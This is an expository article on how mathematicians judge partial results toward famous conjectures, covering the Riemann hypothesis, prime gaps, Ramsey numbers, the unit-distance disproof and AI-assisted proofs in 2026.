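# How to judge whether a partial result toward a famous conjecture is a real advance

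## What is a partial result toward a conjecture?

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true, usually on good evidence, but that nobody has proved. It becomes a theorem once someone proves it by deriving it from accepted axioms and earlier theorems. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, in which mathematicians set out the values of their field, proofs give more certainty than any other kind of argument, and they also give understanding.

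A partial result toward a conjecture is a proved theorem that is weaker than the conjecture but bears on it. Most published work on famous conjectures, which can stay open for a century or more, consists of such results. Many are bounds, which are proved limits on how large or small some quantity can be. A theorem is unconditional if its proof relies on no unproved statement, and conditional if its proof assumes one. A conditional theorem is still a finished piece of mathematics, because the step from assumption to conclusion is fully proved even though the assumption remains open.

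### Partial results on the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 7, for example, the sequence runs 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

The conjecture is obviously true for some numbers. A power of 2 such as 64 can be halved repeatedly until it reaches 1, without using the rule for odd numbers, so the conjecture holds for all powers of 2. This result is a special case, which means it proves the full conclusion for a restricted family of inputs. Although this family is infinite, the result is worth almost nothing because powers of 2 lack the one feature that makes the problem hard.

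A numerical check also gives the full conclusion, but only for the finitely many numbers a computer can work through. Tao (2019), in *Almost all orbits of the Collatz map attain almost bounded values*, cites a check of every starting number up to 2^68, about 2.95 × 10^20. Such a check could have disproved the conjecture by finding a sequence that loops without reaching 1, but it cannot prove the conjecture, because infinitely many numbers always remain unchecked.

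Other partial results cover numbers of every size but prove a weaker constant or exponent than the conjecture requires. Krasikov and Lagarias proved that, for large enough x, at least a fixed multiple of x^0.84 of the numbers up to x reach 1. The Collatz conjecture says that all x of them do. For x = 10^100, ignoring the fixed multiple, the result guarantees this for only about one number in 10^16, even though 0.84 seems close to 1.

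Tao's own theorem is about almost all cases. Earlier authors had shown that almost every starting number N leads to a sequence that at some point falls below N. Allouche improved this bound to roughly N^0.869, and Korec to roughly N^0.792. Applying such a theorem again to the smaller number doesn't necessarily lower the exponent further because, as Tao explains, the sequences might nearly all land on the rare numbers that the theorem leaves out. He avoided this problem by weighting the whole numbers in a different way, which the Collatz rule disturbs less. He then proved that for any function f(N) that grows to infinity, even one as slow as log log log log log N, almost every N leads to a sequence that at some point falls below f(N).

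"Almost all" here means that if each number N has weight 1/N, the weighted share of the numbers up to x for which the statement holds tends to 100 per cent as x grows. The theorem is weaker than the conjecture in two ways, because it allows infinitely many exceptions and because it proves only that the sequence starting at N falls below f(N), not that it reaches 1.

Tao thinks replacing the slowly growing f with a fixed constant is likely to be almost as hard as proving the whole conjecture. He also describes, crediting Ben Green, how his theorem could be combined with the computer check. For any small fraction δ, the theorem gives a constant below which the sequences from all but a share δ of starting numbers must fall. If someone could get one of those constants below 2^68, the check would prove the conjecture for a positive share of all starting numbers. Nobody had done so when he wrote.

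### The Riemann hypothesis

The conjecture at the centre of the recent evidence takes more preparation. A complex number s = σ + it has a real part σ and an imaginary part t, where i is the square root of −1, and one can picture it as a point in a plane, σ units across and t units up. The number t is then the point's height. When σ is greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum

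ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For smaller σ the sum does not converge, but the function can be extended smoothly (in the sense of complex analysis) in exactly one way to the rest of the plane except s = 1, and mathematicians use that extension. Euler showed that the original sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. Because of this, mathematicians can use where ζ equals zero to learn how the primes are spread among the whole numbers.

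The Riemann zeta function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. All its other zeros, the nontrivial ones, have real part between 0 and 1, and the lowest one above the real axis has imaginary part slightly over 14.1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2, and so lies on a vertical line called the critical line. This is the Riemann hypothesis. Any zero off the line would have a mirror image at the same distance on the other side, so a proof only needs to rule out zeros to the right of the line.

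The logarithmic integral, a standard formula, estimates how many primes there are up to x. The further to the right a zero lies, the larger the error in that estimate can be. If the hypothesis holds, the error is never much more than the square root of x.

Mathematicians have also reduced the Riemann hypothesis to problems in other settings. A reduction is a proof that settling one problem would settle another. Fungrim, an online collection of mathematical formulas, lists one example. The Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when, for every whole number n from 2 upward, the divisors of n add up to less than H + e^H log H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality barely holds. This version doesn't mention complex numbers, but it is just as hard to prove, since a proof of either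 statement is a proof of the other.

This report uses three terms related to checking proofs. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before a journal has accepted it. A referee is a specialist whom a journal asks to judge whether a paper is correct and worth publishing. A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step.

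Lean is the most relevant proof assistant here. A small section of its code, the kernel, checks proofs (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Lean's users maintain a shared library of mathematics called Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports the work that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof a day later. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own machine checks finished without errors.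 His draft guide for human readers is currently a reduction, because it derives the hypothesis from thirteen numbered statements without proving any of them outright.

### Three measures of distance

Before that proof, number theorists had several measures of how close they had come. Three of them matter for the results of 2026, and each had a clear record at the end of 2025.

The easiest measure to grasp is the proportion of zeros on the critical line, which specialists write κ. Let N(T) be the number of nontrivial zeros with height between 0 and T, and N₀(T) the number of those that lie on the line. N(T) is close to (T/2π)(log(T/2π) − 1) + 7/8; for T = 100 the formula gives 29.0, and the actual number is 29. κ is the limiting value of N₀(T)/N(T) as T grows, or, if the ratio keeps fluctuating, the lowest level to which it keeps returning. Selberg proved in 1942 that κ is greater than 0,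 and Levinson proved in 1974 that it is greater than 1/3. Pratt, Robles and colleagues raised the bound to slightly over 5/12, or about 41.7 per cent, in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ are on the critical line* (2018). That was the best bound until an AI-generated improvement in 2026.

The five-twelfths figure is a lower bound on the proportion of zeros that lie on the line. The methods of proof could not account for the rest, but nobody had found even one zero off the line.

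Even a bound of 100 per cent would not have proved the hypothesis, as Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explains. If the number of zeros off the critical line below height T grew like the square root of T, there would be infinitely many of them and the hypothesis would be false, but their share of all zeros would still tend to 0 per cent.

A zero-free region measures something else: how far from the line a stray zero could be. It is a set of points where someone has proved that ζ has no zeros, and the known ones hug the right-hand edge of the strip, where the real part is 1. De la Vallée Poussin found one in 1899 whose width at height t is a constant divided by log |t|. Ford (2019), in *Zero-free regions for the Riemann zeta function*, traces the widenings by Littlewood and Chudakov that led up to the work of Vinogradov and Korobov in 1958.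 Their methods show that, for some positive constant c and all large |t|, there is no zero β + it with

1 − β ≤ c / ( (log |t|)^(2/3) · (log log |t|)^(1/3) ).

This was still the record shape at the end of 2025. Ford made every constant explicit, with c = 1/57.54 and no zeros in the region at any height from 3 upward. He also gives a region of de la Vallée Poussin's older shape, with width 1/(8.463 log |t|). A short calculation from his two formulas shows that this older region is wider until the height has more than a thousand digits. At height 10^100, the older region rules out zeros with real part above about 0.9995, but whether there are zeros between there and the critical line remained open.

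Even a narrow zero-free region can be useful. Ford notes that an earlier explicit one, with c = 1/990, was enough to prove that a prime lies between x³ and (x + 1)³ for every x beyond a certain enormous size. But the region's width shrinks toward zero as the height grows, so it does not show that any vertical strip of fixed width is free of zeros all the way up. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that such a strip exists, meaning that for some fixed number below 1, no zero has a larger real part. At the end of 2025, nobody had proved this for any number below 1, not even 0.999999.

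The de Bruijn–Newman constant, Λ, is the least intuitive of the three. Start with a function H₀ that one gets from ζ by multiplying in some standard factors and turning the plane, so that the critical line becomes the horizontal axis of real numbers. A zero of H₀ at x + iy corresponds to a zero of ζ with real part 1/2 − y/2 and height x/2. The Riemann hypothesis then becomes the statement that every zero of H₀ is a real number. Now put H₀ into a family of functions,

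H_τ(z) = ∫₀^∞ e^(τu²) Φ(u) cos(zu) du,

where Φ is a fixed function that dies away very fast and τ is an adjustable number. As τ increases, zeros off the axis move toward it, and once all of them are real they stay real. Λ is the value of τ at which this happens. If Λ is at most 0, the zeros are already real at τ = 0, and so the hypothesis holds exactly when Λ ≤ 0.

De Bruijn's work shows that if no nontrivial zero of ζ has real part above σ, then Λ is at most (2σ − 1)²/2. Since all of these zeros have real part below 1, Λ is at most 1/2. Polymath, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, later lowered the upper bound to 0.22, and Platt and Trudgian then lowered it to 0.2 (Hakimoglu-Brown, *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn-Newman constant*, 2026). Rodgers and Tao proved in 2020 that Λ is at least 0, which makes the Riemann hypothesis equivalent to Λ = 0 (Phaenarete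 Project, *AI for Math Fund 2026 · Full Proposal*, 2026). At the end of 2025, Λ was therefore known to be at least 0 and at most 0.2.

Hakimoglu-Brown's main theorem is a good example of a conditional result. He proves that if no nontrivial zero has real part above 7/8, then Λ ≤ 0.13963. The assumption came from a manuscript that OpenAI had released the day before the date on his draft and that no referee had examined. He therefore made the assumption an explicit hypothesis, so the theorem holds even if OpenAI's argument is wrong. The November proof has since established the assumption, but it also makes the bound obsolete because it gives Λ = 0 directly.

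| Measure | Record at the end of 2025 | Value if the hypothesis holds | Would a proof of that value prove the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of zeros on the critical line | more than 5/12 | 1 | No |
| Zero-free region | Vinogradov–Korobov, with a width that shrinks toward 0 | every point with real part between 1/2 and 1 | Yes |
| De Bruijn–Newman constant | from 0 to 0.2 | 0 | Yes |

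Progress in one row can't be converted into progress in another. The proportion of zeros on the critical line doesn't depend on how far the others stray from it, while a zero-free region limits that distance but not the number of stray zeros. If ζ had just one pair of stray zeros, at real parts 0.01 and 0.99, the proportion would still be 1, but no zero-free half-plane could begin to the left of 0.99. If instead half of all the zeros had real part 0.499 or 0.501, the proportion could not exceed one half, yet the half-plane to the right of 0.501 would contain no zeros.

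A real result on one measure can also fail to improve the record on another. A zero-free half-plane beyond 7/8 would be unprecedented, and Hakimoglu-Brown works out the upper bound on Λ it would give through de Bruijn's theorem alone. That bound is 9/32, or 0.28125, which is worse than the 0.2 that Platt and Trudgian had already proved without a zero-free half-plane.

For the same reason, none of these numbers is a percentage of the hypothesis solved. They record what particular methods could prove, and equal steps need not take equal effort. Getting from one third to five-twelfths took from 1974 to 2018, and that doesn't show how much work the remaining seven-twelfths would take. The percentage would also depend on the measure chosen. At the end of 2025, the proportion of zeros would have given 42 percent. The de Bruijn–Newman constant would have given 60 percent, since its upper bound had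 come down from 0.5 to 0.2 and the target is 0. The zero-free region would have given 0 percent, since its width shrinks to nothing.

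## How do mathematicians tell a large advance from a small one?

Mathematicians judge a partial result by several criteria, which can conflict, because no single number measures progress toward a conjecture. In *What is good mathematics?*, Tao lists 21 qualities that a piece of mathematics can have. It may solve a major problem, introduce a technique, uncover an unexpected phenomenon or supply a lemma that others use repeatedly. Tao finds no natural ranking of these qualities, partly because fields need different things at different times. One field may need solutions to pressing problems, while another needs a theory to organise its many results. He also observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with others. This can take years to become visible, so early judgements are less reliable than later ones.

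Mathematicians usually judge a better bound first by the kind of improvement it makes. Suppose the best upper bound is 5n². Lowering the exponent to give 5n^1.9 makes the bound 100 times smaller at n = 10^20, and the factor keeps growing with n. Lowering the constant to give 4n² makes the bound a fifth smaller at every n. If the bound were 5n² + n, improving the lower-order term n would make no visible difference once n is large. The first finite bound on a quantity that might have been infinite usually counts for more than any of these improvements.

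Experts also ask how long the old record had stood and how hard people had tried to beat it. They consider whether the proof introduces a new method or applies an old one more carefully, what else follows from it, and how soon others build on it.

### Bounded gaps between primes

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Primes thin out as numbers grow, so it isn't obvious that any particular gap keeps recurring. Mathematicians write H₁ for the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often, and the conjecture is that H₁ = 2. Nobody had proved unconditionally that H₁ is finite until 2013, when Yitang Zhang proved that it is at most 70 million.

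According to MathWorld, the Polymath collaboration's eighth project, Polymath8, then lowered the bound to 4,680, James Maynard to 600, and Polymath8 again to 246. Going from 70 million to 246 reduced the bound by a factor of about 285,000, but this only improved a constant, whereas Zhang had proved the first finite bound. Maynard's step reduced the bound by a factor of less than eight, but it mattered more than its size suggests because it came from a new version of the sieve, a method for filtering out numbers that have small factors. Maynard used it to prove that for every m, infinitely many intervals of some fixed length contain at least m primes, while Zhang's argument gives only pairs.

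The record of 246 lasted until 2026. All of these proofs add a list of offsets, such as 0, 2, 6, to a number n. The list must be admissible, meaning that no prime always divides one of the resulting numbers. The list 0, 2, 4 fails because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. If every admissible list of k offsets gives at least two primes for infinitely many n, then H₁ is at most the span of the narrowest such list. For k = 50, that span is 246. A proof for k = 2 would prove the twin prime conjecture.

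Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) lowered k to 49 and the bound to 240, which she describes as the smallest possible improvement. Several groups have since claimed lower bounds. Song and Yue's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (2026) claims 236, and *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, by Charton, Hong and colleagues, builds on Stadlmann's work to claim 212. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* claims the lowest bound, 186, and the company credits the proof to its model GPT-6 Astra.

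| Bound on H₁ | Number of offsets k | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 105 | Maynard |
| 246 | 50 | Polymath8 |
| 240 | 49 | Stadlmann |
| 236 | 48 | Song and Yue |
| 212 | 45 | Charton and colleagues |
| 186 | 40 | OpenAI |

Not all of the new bounds are as well established as the old one, 246. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Chen, Hariharan and colleagues, describes a computer-checked proof of 246 that assumes only the established Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. In October 2026, Lewulis's *Clusters of primes revisited* still referred to improved bounds on H₁ as claims in several preprints.

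Even if 186 is correct, it is the same kind of change as 240. The bound took about 12 years to move, so Stadlmann's 240 scores highly on the longevity criterion, but it scores close to zero on the size of the change. The case for it has to rest on the method. Stadlmann points out that Polymath8 reached 246 using only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which describes how evenly primes spread, on average, among the possible remainders after division. Zhang and others had proved stronger estimates, but only for divisors of a restricted form. *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes* (Stadlmann, 2023) had already improved one of those estimates, raising an exponent by 1/600, from 1/2 + 7/300 to 1/2 + 1/40. OpenAI's proof of 186 relies on Stadlmann's estimates.

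A large numerical improvement can be a small advance. Lewulis lowered H₂, the corresponding bound for three consecutive primes, from 398,130 to 31,140, nearly a factor of 13. He did this with a family of functions that earlier authors had already used to estimate gaps among much longer runs of primes.

None of this brings a gap of 2 within reach. In a comment printed at the front of Broughan's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, the number theorist Andrew Granville estimates that the known techniques would at best give 12, or arguably 6. The November proof doesn't directly help either, because even the generalized Riemann hypothesis adds little to what the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already provides for this method.

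### Zero density and primes in short intervals

While a zero-free region rules out stray zeros of the zeta function, a zero-density estimate limits how many there can be. Let N(σ, T) be the number of zeros with real part at least σ and height between 0 and T. Results of Ingham from 1940 and Huxley from 1972 together gave

N(σ, T) ≤ T^(A(1 − σ)), with A = 12/5,

apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of T. In *New large value estimates for Dirichlet polynomials* (2024), Larry Guth and James Maynard lowered A to 30/13, or from 2.4 to about 2.31. For σ = 3/4 and T = 10^100, ignoring the extra factor, the limit on the number of stray zeros falls from 10^60 to about 10^57.7, which makes it 200 times smaller.

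This is a change of exponent, and it carries over directly to the primes. A given value of A guarantees that, for all large x, the interval from x to x + x^θ contains about the expected number of primes if θ is greater than 1 − 1/A. The old value of A put this threshold at 7/12, and the new one lowers it to 17/30. At x = 10^100, that makes the interval about 46 times shorter. If a small share of intervals are allowed to be exceptions, the threshold is 1 − 2/A, which falls from 1/6 to 2/15.

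Whether Guth and Maynard's theorem is an improvement depends on whether one wants to know how many primes an interval contains or only that it contains one. Baker, Harman and Pintz proved in 2001 that an interval of length x^0.525 contains at least one prime. Guth and Maynard's theorem gives the expected number of primes, but it needs a longer interval, with exponent 17/30 (about 0.567), so it does not replace the older result.

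Guth and Maynard's method was the main reason for the excitement. A zero off the critical line forces certain finite sums of waves, called Dirichlet polynomials, to be unusually large at its height, so limiting how often the sums are large also limits the number of these zeros. Ingham's 1940 bound had been the best available at σ = 3/4 until Guth and Maynard found a new way to control the sums there.

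A new method can remain valuable after someone proves the conjecture, even though a record number loses its value. The November proof makes both exponents obsolete, because N(σ, T) is now known to be 0 for every σ above 1/2, and the count of primes is right for every θ above 1/2. But Guth and Maynard's theorem is about Dirichlet polynomials rather than zeros, and it is as useful for other problems as it was before.

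### Diagonal Ramsey numbers

Any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. The diagonal Ramsey number R(k) is the smallest group size that guarantees k people who all know one another or k who are all strangers, and R(3) = 6. Erdős and Szekeres proved in 1935 that R(k) is less than 4^k, and Erdős proved in 1947 that it is at least about (√2)^k.

Thomason in 1988, Conlon in 2009 and Sah in 2020 each divided the upper bound on R(k) by a larger factor than before. These factors all grow more slowly than any exponential, so the base stayed at 4. In *An exponential improvement for diagonal Ramsey* (2023), Campos, Griffiths, Morris and Sahasrabudhe proved that R(k) ≤ (4 − ε)^k for all large enough k, with ε = 1/128.

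The saving over 4^k is then a factor of (512/511)^k, which is about 7 at k = 1,000 and about 310 million at k = 10,000. But Erdős and Szekeres had proved a slightly better bound than 4^k, the binomial coefficient C(2k − 2, k − 1), which is about 224 times smaller than 4^k at k = 1,000. At that size the formula from 2023 is worse than the one from 1935. It becomes better when k is a little above 3,000, and at k = 10,000 it is better by a factor of more than 400,000. The theorem applies only to large k and doesn't guarantee its bound at these particular values, but the arithmetic illustrates why experts care more about the form of a bound than about its value at any one point.

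A year later Gupta, Ndiaye, Norin and Wei reworked the argument and lowered the base to about 3.8, a drop of about 0.19 compared with less than 0.01 in 2023. At k = 1,000 the new bound is about 10^22 times smaller than 4^k. The 2023 step from 4 to 3.992 was still the larger advance, because nobody had been able to lower the base for 88 years, and the later group had a working method to improve.

### The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture

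In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly an inch apart. As Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains, nine dots spaced an inch apart in a row contain eight such pairs, while a three-by-three grid contains 12. Erdős got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some positive constant c, by choosing the spacing of a grid carefully. The c/log log n term shrinks to 0 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper bound was n^(4/3), which Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984.

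In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs at distance 1. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter proof that they checked themselves.

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. He kept this number system and let the patch of grid grow. The new proof moves through a sequence of ever larger number systems, each of which forms a lattice, or regular grid, in a space of higher dimension than the last. The argument then runs as follows:

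1. In each system, form a large number of products of prime factors and sort them into classes. If there are far more products than classes, many products must share a class.
2. Ratios of products in the same class give many numbers whose absolute value is exactly 1 in every coordinate.
3. Take all the lattice points in a region of fixed radius. Adding one of the numbers from step 2 to a lattice point gives another point that is one unit away in every coordinate.
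4. Keep only one coordinate, which is a complex number and so a point in the plane. The pairs are still one unit apart.

The number of classes has to stay small compared with the number of products. Golod and Shafarevich's work from the 1960s provides number systems where this holds.

The first explicit value of ε, in the paper by Alon and colleagues, was about 6.24 × 10^−38. With that value, n^ε reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10^36 digits. The conjecture was about the exponent, so even an ε this small disproves it. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened each step and got an exponent of 1.014. The extra factor is then n^0.014, which reaches 2 when n has about 22 digits, ignoring a constant. The result settles Erdős's conjecture but only partly answers the underlying question, because the true exponent could be anywhere from 1.014 to the unchanged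 upper bound of 4/3.

Most of the published assessments come from Alon and colleagues, whose paper ends with a personal comment from each of its nine authors. OpenAI had asked them to check the proof. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof came close. Jacob Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Daniel Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. His praise carries some weight because he is hard to impress. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes him calling another AI solution, to Erdős problem #1196, "reasonably interesting", and reports that he was relatively unimpressed by AI results up to then.

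The same mathematicians also explained why the result was a smaller advance than it might have been. Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn it was a disproof, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, noted that the construction introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the assembled experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, since most people believed the conjecture. Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed, and he warned against calling a proof obvious once it is finished.

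Gowers suggests a rough measure of how hard a proof is to find, based on the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid to other number systems, and to let the degree of those systems increase. He guesses that Guth and Katz's 2015 solution of the closely related distinct-distances problem would need a much longer series, though he admits that he is speculating about the lengths. The measure doesn't capture how much the theorem matters.

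The disproof does well when judged by its consequences. Within days, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used number systems of growing degree to disprove another conjecture of Erdős. It stated that for any set of n numbers, the number of distinct sums of two members or the number of distinct products of two members is always close to n². The whole numbers from 1 to n, for example, have few sums but many products, and the reverse is true of the first n powers of 2. Bloom and colleagues constructed sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most n^(2 − c), for a fixed c > 0. They report that the main ideas were human, although the unit-distance result had prompted them to try.

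In July, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reported disproofs by an AI agent. Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, then proved that the kind of construction used in those disproofs can't give a counterexample in any single fixed number system. The conjecture for whole numbers, which had been Erdős's main interest, remains open.

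Speed of follow-up is harder to interpret than it used to be. The online list *Erdős unit distance exponent* records seven successive claims between 21 and 25 May to a better exponent than Sawin's, from 1.0318 to 1.0358, all marked unverified. Several people had used ChatGPT to search for better parameters. Such follow-up shows that a result is easy to adjust, whereas the sum-product disproof shows that the idea behind the result works on a different problem. Sawin showed that his general method can't give an exponent above about 1.243, so adjusting it can't reach 4/3.

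### Scales of significance

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a four-grade scale to estimate how notable a solution would be for each problem in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026), its collection of unsolved problems for AI systems. The grades are moderately interesting, solid result, major advance and breakthrough. Each problem also has estimates of how many mathematicians have seriously tried it and how long an expert would need to solve it.

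Grading a problem in advance protects the grade from hindsight. Nobody can call the problem easy because the solution turned out to be short, or important because an AI solved it. But the grade can't reflect how someone solves the problem. For the unit-distance conjecture, a proof and a disproof would have received the same grade, although Gowers and Bloom would have valued a proof more highly. It's also not obvious how to grade a partial result this way. Stadlmann's 240 doesn't solve the twin prime problem, so someone would have had to pose "improve on 246" as a separate problem and grade that.

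Google DeepMind developed a scale for grading mathematical results in its work on Aletheia, a system of AI agents for research mathematics. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng and colleagues grade finished results from level 0 to level 4: negligible novelty, minor novelty, publishable research, major advance and landmark breakthrough. They grade the AI's share of the work separately, and they put none of their own results above level 2.

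Keeping autonomy separate from significance is useful because the two are easy to confuse. Some of the attention to the unit-distance result was about who, or what, had found it. The significance levels are less precise. Gowers's verdict puts the disproof at level 3 or higher. Alon's praise might suggest level 4 and Wood's comments might not, and the labels alone aren't enough to decide. The 240 bound and a first solution to an obscure problem could both be at level 2, for different reasons. A reader who sees only the level can't tell whether a result changed an exponent or a constant, or whether its method is new.

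Grading results by the level of journal they would suit is an older habit, and it is widespread in reports on AI. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on 18 research projects and obtained five original results. Experts judged three of these comparable to work in established specialist journals. The comparison is useful because mathematicians regularly make such judgements as referees, and they can apply the same standard to a machine's work as to a person's.

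A hypothetical acceptance is still weaker evidence than a real one. Gowers was describing a quick opinion, and he says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. In the *QED* study, the experts who checked the proofs had proposed the problems themselves, so they already thought the questions worth answering. Acceptance also depends on what else a journal has received, because pages in top journals are scarce, as Tao notes.

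A journal's name also combines several qualities, and a result can have some without the others. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method proposed by Yurii Nesterov in 1983 always converges. The question had been open for 42 years, and Ryu thinks the answer would merit a top optimization journal even without the AI. He also said he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution.

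## Can a better bound leave the conjecture as far away as before?

A better bound brings a conjecture no closer if the method behind it can never prove the conjecture. Mathematicians can sometimes show that a whole class of methods has such a limit, and they call the argument a barrier. They usually construct one by finding two situations in which the information these methods use is the same, but the desired conclusion holds in only one. No argument from that information alone can then prove the conclusion.

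### The parity problem

The best-known barrier concerns sieves. A sieve starts with a set of numbers and estimates of how many of them are divisible by each small number. Half of the numbers up to a million are multiples of 2, a third are multiples of 3 and a sixth are multiples of both. So a half plus a third minus a sixth, or two thirds, are multiples of 2 or 3. Removing these, then the multiples of 5, 7, 11 and so on, would eventually leave little but primes. But each estimate has a small error and the errors add up, so the sieve has to stop early.

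Atle Selberg found a limit that remains however well one controls the errors. His argument runs as follows:

1. Split the whole numbers up to x into those with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number, counting repeats. The number 10 = 2 × 5 is in the even class and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 is in the odd class.
2. The two classes are almost equal in size when x is large. This is one form of the prime number theorem.
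3. The multiples of any fixed d also split almost equally. Each of them is d times some number m, and multiplying by d either leaves every m in its class or moves every m to the other class. So the multiples of d split as evenly as the numbers up to x/d do.
4. A sieve therefore starts from almost the same data for both classes, and any minimum number of primes that follows from the data must hold for both.
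5. Every prime has one prime factor, so the odd class contains all the primes and the even class contains none. The minimum can only be zero, or close to it.

For the numbers up to a million, the two classes compare like this:

| | Even number of prime factors | Odd number of prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers | 499,735 | 500,265 |
| Multiples of 10 | 49,856 | 50,144 |
| Multiples of 100 | 4,953 | 5,047 |
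| Primes | 0 | 78,498 |

Sieves can still give upper bounds, but these are too large by a factor of at least about 2. A bound that holds for the odd class has to allow for 78,498 primes among half a million numbers, which is twice the density among all numbers up to a million.

One way to look for twin primes is to sieve the numbers p + 2, where p is prime. If nearly all of these had an even number of prime factors, there might be only finitely many twin primes, and the divisibility counts a sieve uses would not reveal it. Chen Jingrun proved in 1973 that for infinitely many primes p, the number p + 2 is either prime or a product of two primes. Parity doesn't prevent this result, because it allows numbers with either an odd number of prime factors (primes) or an even number (products of two primes). Removing the products of two primes from the theorem would require telling these two kinds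 of number apart, which a sieve can't do by itself.

Sieves have a corresponding limit for prime gaps. Polymath8, the collaboration that proved the bound of 246, also showed that sieves could bring H₁ down to 6 if a very strong conjecture about the distribution of primes (the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture) were true. Under that conjecture, at least two of n, n + 2 and n + 6 are prime for infinitely many n. Suppose we keep only the n for which n and n + 6 are in the same parity class and n + 2 is in the other. Mathematicians expect this selection to leave the divisibility counts in the same proportions, although nobody has proved it. Two primes are always in the same class, so among the selected triples only n and n + 6 can both be prime. The sieve therefore can't guarantee a gap of 2 or 4.

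The lowest of the 2026 claims described above, 186, is far above 6, so it doesn't test this limit. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) presents conjectures from a machine-assisted search and suggests that one of its open problems could offer a new approach to the parity problem. This approach has not been proved to work, and the paper rates one of the original machine-made conjectures as almost as difficult as the parity problem.

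The barrier applies only to arguments that use nothing but divisibility counts. In 1998 John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec got past it for a different problem by adding another kind of information, and proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴. A claimed proof of the twin prime conjecture that uses only a better sieve must therefore contain a mistake, and someone judging such a claim can look for the step that brings in other information, which should be identifiable if the proof is correct.

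### From Selberg to five-twelfths

Bounds on the proportion of zeros on the critical line have improved gradually over a longer period. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, and he and Littlewood later proved that the number of these below height T is at least a fixed multiple of T. But the total number of zeros below height T grows faster, like T log T, so the proportion on the line could still have been zero.

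Selberg ruled that out in 1942. Pearce-Crump (2026) explains the idea in *Optimising Selberg's method for critical zeros*. Hardy's function Z(t) is real-valued and equals zero exactly when ζ has a zero on the critical line at height t, so there must be such a zero wherever Z changes sign. If Z kept the same sign, its average would agree in size with the average of its absolute value, so a difference between the two reveals a sign change. But rare, very large values of Z make this comparison weak. Selberg multiplied Z by the square of a function called a mollifier, which reduces those large values without reversing any signs.

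Levinson's method of 1974 instead limits how many zeros can lie off the line. Levinson combined ζ with its derivative and estimated the size of the combination slightly to the left of the line, again with a mollifier. The length of the mollifier limits the proportion of zeros that one can prove are on the line. All records from 1974 until 2026 came from this method.

| Year | Who | Proven proportion on the line | Method |
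|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Selberg | more than 0 | Selberg's |
| 1947 | Min | 1/14,074,731 | Selberg's |
| 1974 | Levinson | 1/3 | Levinson's |
| 1989 | Conrey | 2/5 | Levinson's |
| 2018 | Pratt and colleagues | 5/12 | Levinson's |
| 2026 | Pearce-Crump | 0.0678 | Selberg's |

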